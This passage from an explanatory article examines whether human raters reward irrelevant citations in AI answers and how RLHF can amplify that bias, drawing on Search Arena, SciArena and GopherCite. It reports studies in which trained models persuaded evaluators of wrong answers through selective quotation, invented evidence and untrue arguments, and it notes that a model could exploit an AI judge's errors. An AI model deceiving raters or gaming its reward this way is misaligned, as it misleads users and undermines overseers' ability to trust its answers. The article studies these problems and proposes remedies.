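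To separate these explanations, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the advice and the quality of the citations independently. Participants would see right and wrong recommendations, each with supporting evidence, evidence that is only on the same topic, contradictory evidence, or no citation. Pairing wrong advice with contradictory evidence would most directly test whether people use the content of sources to catch errors. Assigning the evidence at random would also remove the problem of persuaded physicians giving kinder ratings, because the researchers would know what each passage supported before anyone read it.

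## What this means for training models on human ratings

The experiments so far measured people's reactions to fixed AI answers. But AI developers also use people's reactions to train models, so a preference for citations can change the answers. If people reward an irrelevant citation as much as one that supports the answer, training could produce models that add more citations without improving their quality.

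### How a vote reaches a model

A *rater* reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer. Thousands of these choices make up the *preference data*. Suppose both answers say that Einstein was born in Ulm, and one links to a page about Ulm's football club. A rater who doesn't open the link may choose that answer because it looks better researched.

The developer then trains a *reward model*, which reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. The usual way to connect scores to votes is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the probability that a rater chooses A is

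1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model sees which answer won but not why. If answers with links win more often, a link will raise the score even when the page behind it is about football.

Finally, the developer trains the original model to write answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. Training raises the score, but it improves correctness only to the extent that raters can recognise a correct answer.

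### Do raters reward support?

*Search Arena* is a public website where people ask two anonymous AI models with web search their own questions and can vote for the better answer. Between March and May 2025, its researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. By January 2026, its leaderboard had 183,043 votes, so developers who want a high rank have good reason to care what voters like.

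To find out what voters liked, the researchers added features of the answers, such as the number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry formula. The lead *a* − *b* then depends on the models' general strength plus, for each feature, a coefficient times the difference between the two answers. Answers with more citations tended to win (a coefficient of 0.209), as did longer ones (0.334). For about 780 conversations, the researchers also downloaded the cited pages and had an AI model label each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

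These numbers measure the effect of a relative difference in citations, not of one extra citation. The method, from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), divides the difference between two answers' citation counts by their sum. Six citations against four gives (6 − 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.2, while three against one gives 0.5, although the gap is two both times. LMSYS then normalises the result without saying exactly how, but one unit is probably one standard deviation.

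An answer with a one-unit lead in supporting citations would win 57.1% of votes against an otherwise equal answer, and one with the same lead in irrelevant citations would win 56.8%. If one answer led by one unit in supporting citations and the other led by one unit in irrelevant ones, the first would win 50.3% of votes. A reward model that fitted these votes perfectly would therefore reward supporting citations only slightly more than irrelevant ones.

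That conclusion is quite uncertain. There were only about 780 votes, and a rough calculation puts the uncertainty on the difference between the two coefficients at about ±0.2. Voters could therefore favour supporting citations by 55 to 45, or irrelevant ones by about as much. Many of the irrelevant citations were also hard to spot. The examples the researchers looked at included pages on a neighbouring topic and claims that strayed slightly from the source, which are easier to miss than a link to a completely unrelated page. The analysis is also correlational, so voters may have been responding partly to something else that tends to accompany citations, such as a more thorough answer.

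A second set of votes suggests the opposite. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar site where 102 researchers voted on answers to questions about scientific literature. In each comparison, both models received the same 30 passages from papers and wrote answers that cited them. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model label the citations in 3,000 of the comparisons, and they combined irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category. The percentages below show how often an answer with a one-unit lead would win, assuming both studies used the same units.

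| | *Search Arena* | *SciArena* |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | +0.285 (57.1%) | +0.155 (53.9%) |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.273 (56.8%) | −0.154 (46.2%), including contradicting ones |
| Number of citations | +0.209 (55.2%) | +0.039 (51.0%) |
| Length | +0.334 (58.3%) | +0.141 (53.5%) |

In *SciArena*, if one answer had more supporting citations and the other had more irrelevant ones, the first would win 57.7% of the time. That preference is mild, but a reward model could learn it.

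*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 12,249 of the *SciArena* votes. They separated the number of citations from their variety, which they measured by how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. If one answer cites four papers once each and another cites the same four papers twice each, their citations are equally varied, but the second answer has twice as many. They also controlled for each answer's length and for how much content it had that the other answer lacked.

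With those controls, an extra standard deviation of variety raised an answer's chance of winning a researcher's vote by 1.8 percentage points, while an extra standard deviation of citations lowered it by 3.5. The original *SciArena* analysis had found a slight preference for more citations on the same site. The effect probably reversed because, when variety is held constant, extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer has already used. This also resolves part of the apparent conflict with *Search Arena*, whose citation count did not separate new sources from variety.

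The rest of the conflict has several possible causes. Researchers may know the papers in their field well enough to spot a wrong citation without opening it. They could also consult the cited sources, and checking sources is part of their job, while someone who asks a website to recommend a laptop has less reason to check. When three experts judged 100 of the *Search Arena* comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. That figure doesn't show whether citations explained the disagreements, so it isn't clear how much each cause matters. Hou and colleagues did not measure citation support, so the 3,000 comparisons in *SciArena* are the main evidence that expert votes reward it.

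Hou and colleagues also studied 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators from another dataset, ResearchQA. These annotators again preferred varied citations (+11.7 points) and fewer of them (−6.5). They also penalised answers whose citation numbers did not match the reference list (−10.1). A rater can see that flaw without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that the annotators checked whether the sources supported the claims.

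Developers often replace human raters with AI models because the models are cheaper. Hou and colleagues tested four of these model judges on the same comparisons, and none significantly penalised mismatches with the reference list. In a further test, the researchers damaged the references in one of the two answers. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges. The judges could not open the links.

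### How training can magnify a small preference

A 57% win rate may sound too small to matter, and it fits the small gains in trust that Li and Aral measured. Training can make it much larger. Developers usually limit how far a model may drift from its original behaviour, with a setting called β. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds that the model writes answer A rather than answer B by

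exp((*a* − *b*) / β)

so a small β turns a small lead into a large change. The table takes two answers that the model was equally likely to write before training and sets β to 0.1.

| Answer A's advantage over answer B | Raters choose A | Trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more supporting citations (*Search Arena*) | 57.1% | 94.5% |
| One unit more irrelevant citations (*Search Arena*) | 56.8% | 93.9% |
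| Lead in supporting citations against a lead in irrelevant ones (*Search Arena*) | 50.3% | 53.0% |
| The same comparison with the *SciArena* coefficients | 57.7% | 95.6% |

Real training falls short of this ideal, and developers choose different values of β, but the calculation shows why the choice of raters matters so much. Training on votes like those in *Search Arena* would make a model cite far more, with little effect on whether its citations support its claims, while training on votes like those in *SciArena* would make it favor citations that do.

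Training on people's preferences seems able to change a model's judgements about citations. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence needed a citation more. People most often chose medical claims. Most models chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did, and chose sentences with numbers or personal names less often.

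Ando and Harada then trained five models on about half of the pairs, using a method that learns directly from people's choices without a separate reward model. On the remaining pairs, the models' agreement with people rose by an average of 5.76% relative to where each had started, though two of the five got slightly worse. The smallest model improved by 11.8%, but it had started at chance, so it still agreed with people only about 56% of the time. The study tested which sentence a model would pick, and did not measure whether its answers became more accurate or its citations supported them better.

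A bias towards citations does not necessarily make answers less accurate. If right and wrong answers can earn the same bonus by adding an irrelevant link, the bonus cancels out and the reward model ranks them as it did before. Accuracy suffers when citations outweigh correctness, for example when a wrong answer with six links beats a right answer with none. Rewarding any citation at all also misses a chance to improve accuracy. Wrong answers are usually harder to support, so rewarding only citations that support the answer would indirectly favour right answers. None of these studies trained a model on votes that favour citations and then measured its accuracy, so the step from biased votes to wrong answers is an inference.

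The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who measured correctness before and after training, though not with web citations. They had a small language model choose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage but didn't have time to read it all.

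One version of the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a general site of the same kind as *Search Arena*. Training against it raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming tasks, where approval rose by 14.3 points.

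The evaluators' comments suggest that the trained model persuaded them of wrong answers by quoting selectively, inventing evidence, and making arguments that were consistent but untrue. A citation that looks right but doesn't support the claim would mislead people in the same way. However, the models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The study shows that ordinary preference training can make wrong answers more convincing, but it doesn't show how often this happens in current models or how much citations contribute.

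### What could fix the ratings

The simplest fix is to subtract the boost that citations give to ratings. LMSYS did this for length and formatting on Chatbot Arena by estimating how much each affected votes and leaving those effects out of the models' scores. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh. Doing the same for citations would stop a model from gaining points by adding links, but it would also remove the reward for good citations.

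Raters could instead judge support separately from preference. Some early systems that cited sources were already trained this way. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) learned from human preferences to answer questions with references from the web. DeepMind's GopherCite followed a few months later. Its raters judged whether each of two answers was a plausible reply and whether the accompanying evidence supported it, and only then chose the answer they preferred (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). The reward model learned to predict all three judgements.

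If raters scored support separately, the link to Ulm's football club would count against an answer even if they liked the answer overall. But people may not make the two judgements independently, as the study of dermatology physicians suggested. GopherCite's raters were instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. That probably kept some errors out of the training data, but it combined support and truth in one rating, and the truth part depended on what each rater knew.

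Menick and colleagues acknowledged that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", which limits their method. GopherCite took its pages from Google Search and did not filter out unreliable ones. It could also pick misleading evidence from an authoritative source.

Another option is to make citations easier to check. GopherCite put a quotation next to each answer and forced it to match the source word for word. Raters could then judge whether the quotation supported the answer without opening a page, which matters because most people in Kim's experiment never clicked a link. Hou and colleagues recommend reading tools that bring up the key passages, along with clear instructions on how to judge citations. Exact quotation rules out invented evidence, but the model still selects what to quote, and a sentence can mislead without the paragraph around it.

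Giving raters more time would help them look for that context, but it may not be enough. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on human judgements made without a time limit. Training against that reward model still raised evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers from 41.0% to 65.1%. Those evaluators again had only three minutes each, so we can't tell from this result how many errors they would have caught with more time.

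An AI judge can avoid the problem of unopened links by reading every cited page and lowering the reward for each claim that the page doesn't support. *Search Arena* and *SciArena* used judges like this to analyse votes, and the same labels could be used in training. The judge needs to be given the page itself, because the judges in Hou's experiment reacted so little to swapped links. It also makes mistakes, as the disagreements between judges in the citation audits showed, and a model that trains against it for long enough may learn to exploit them. Having people regularly check a sample of its labels would help to catch this.

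Even a perfect judge of support would have accepted the outdated article on PayPal's website, because the article did name Alex Chriss as chief executive. All of these remedies except the first compare an answer with its source, but finding an error in the source requires other evidence, such as a more recent article. Developers can also reward correct answers directly when they already know them. But simple factual questions made up only 19.3% of those on *Search Arena*. Most of the others asked for help such as recommendations, analysis or advice, which often have no single correct answer.
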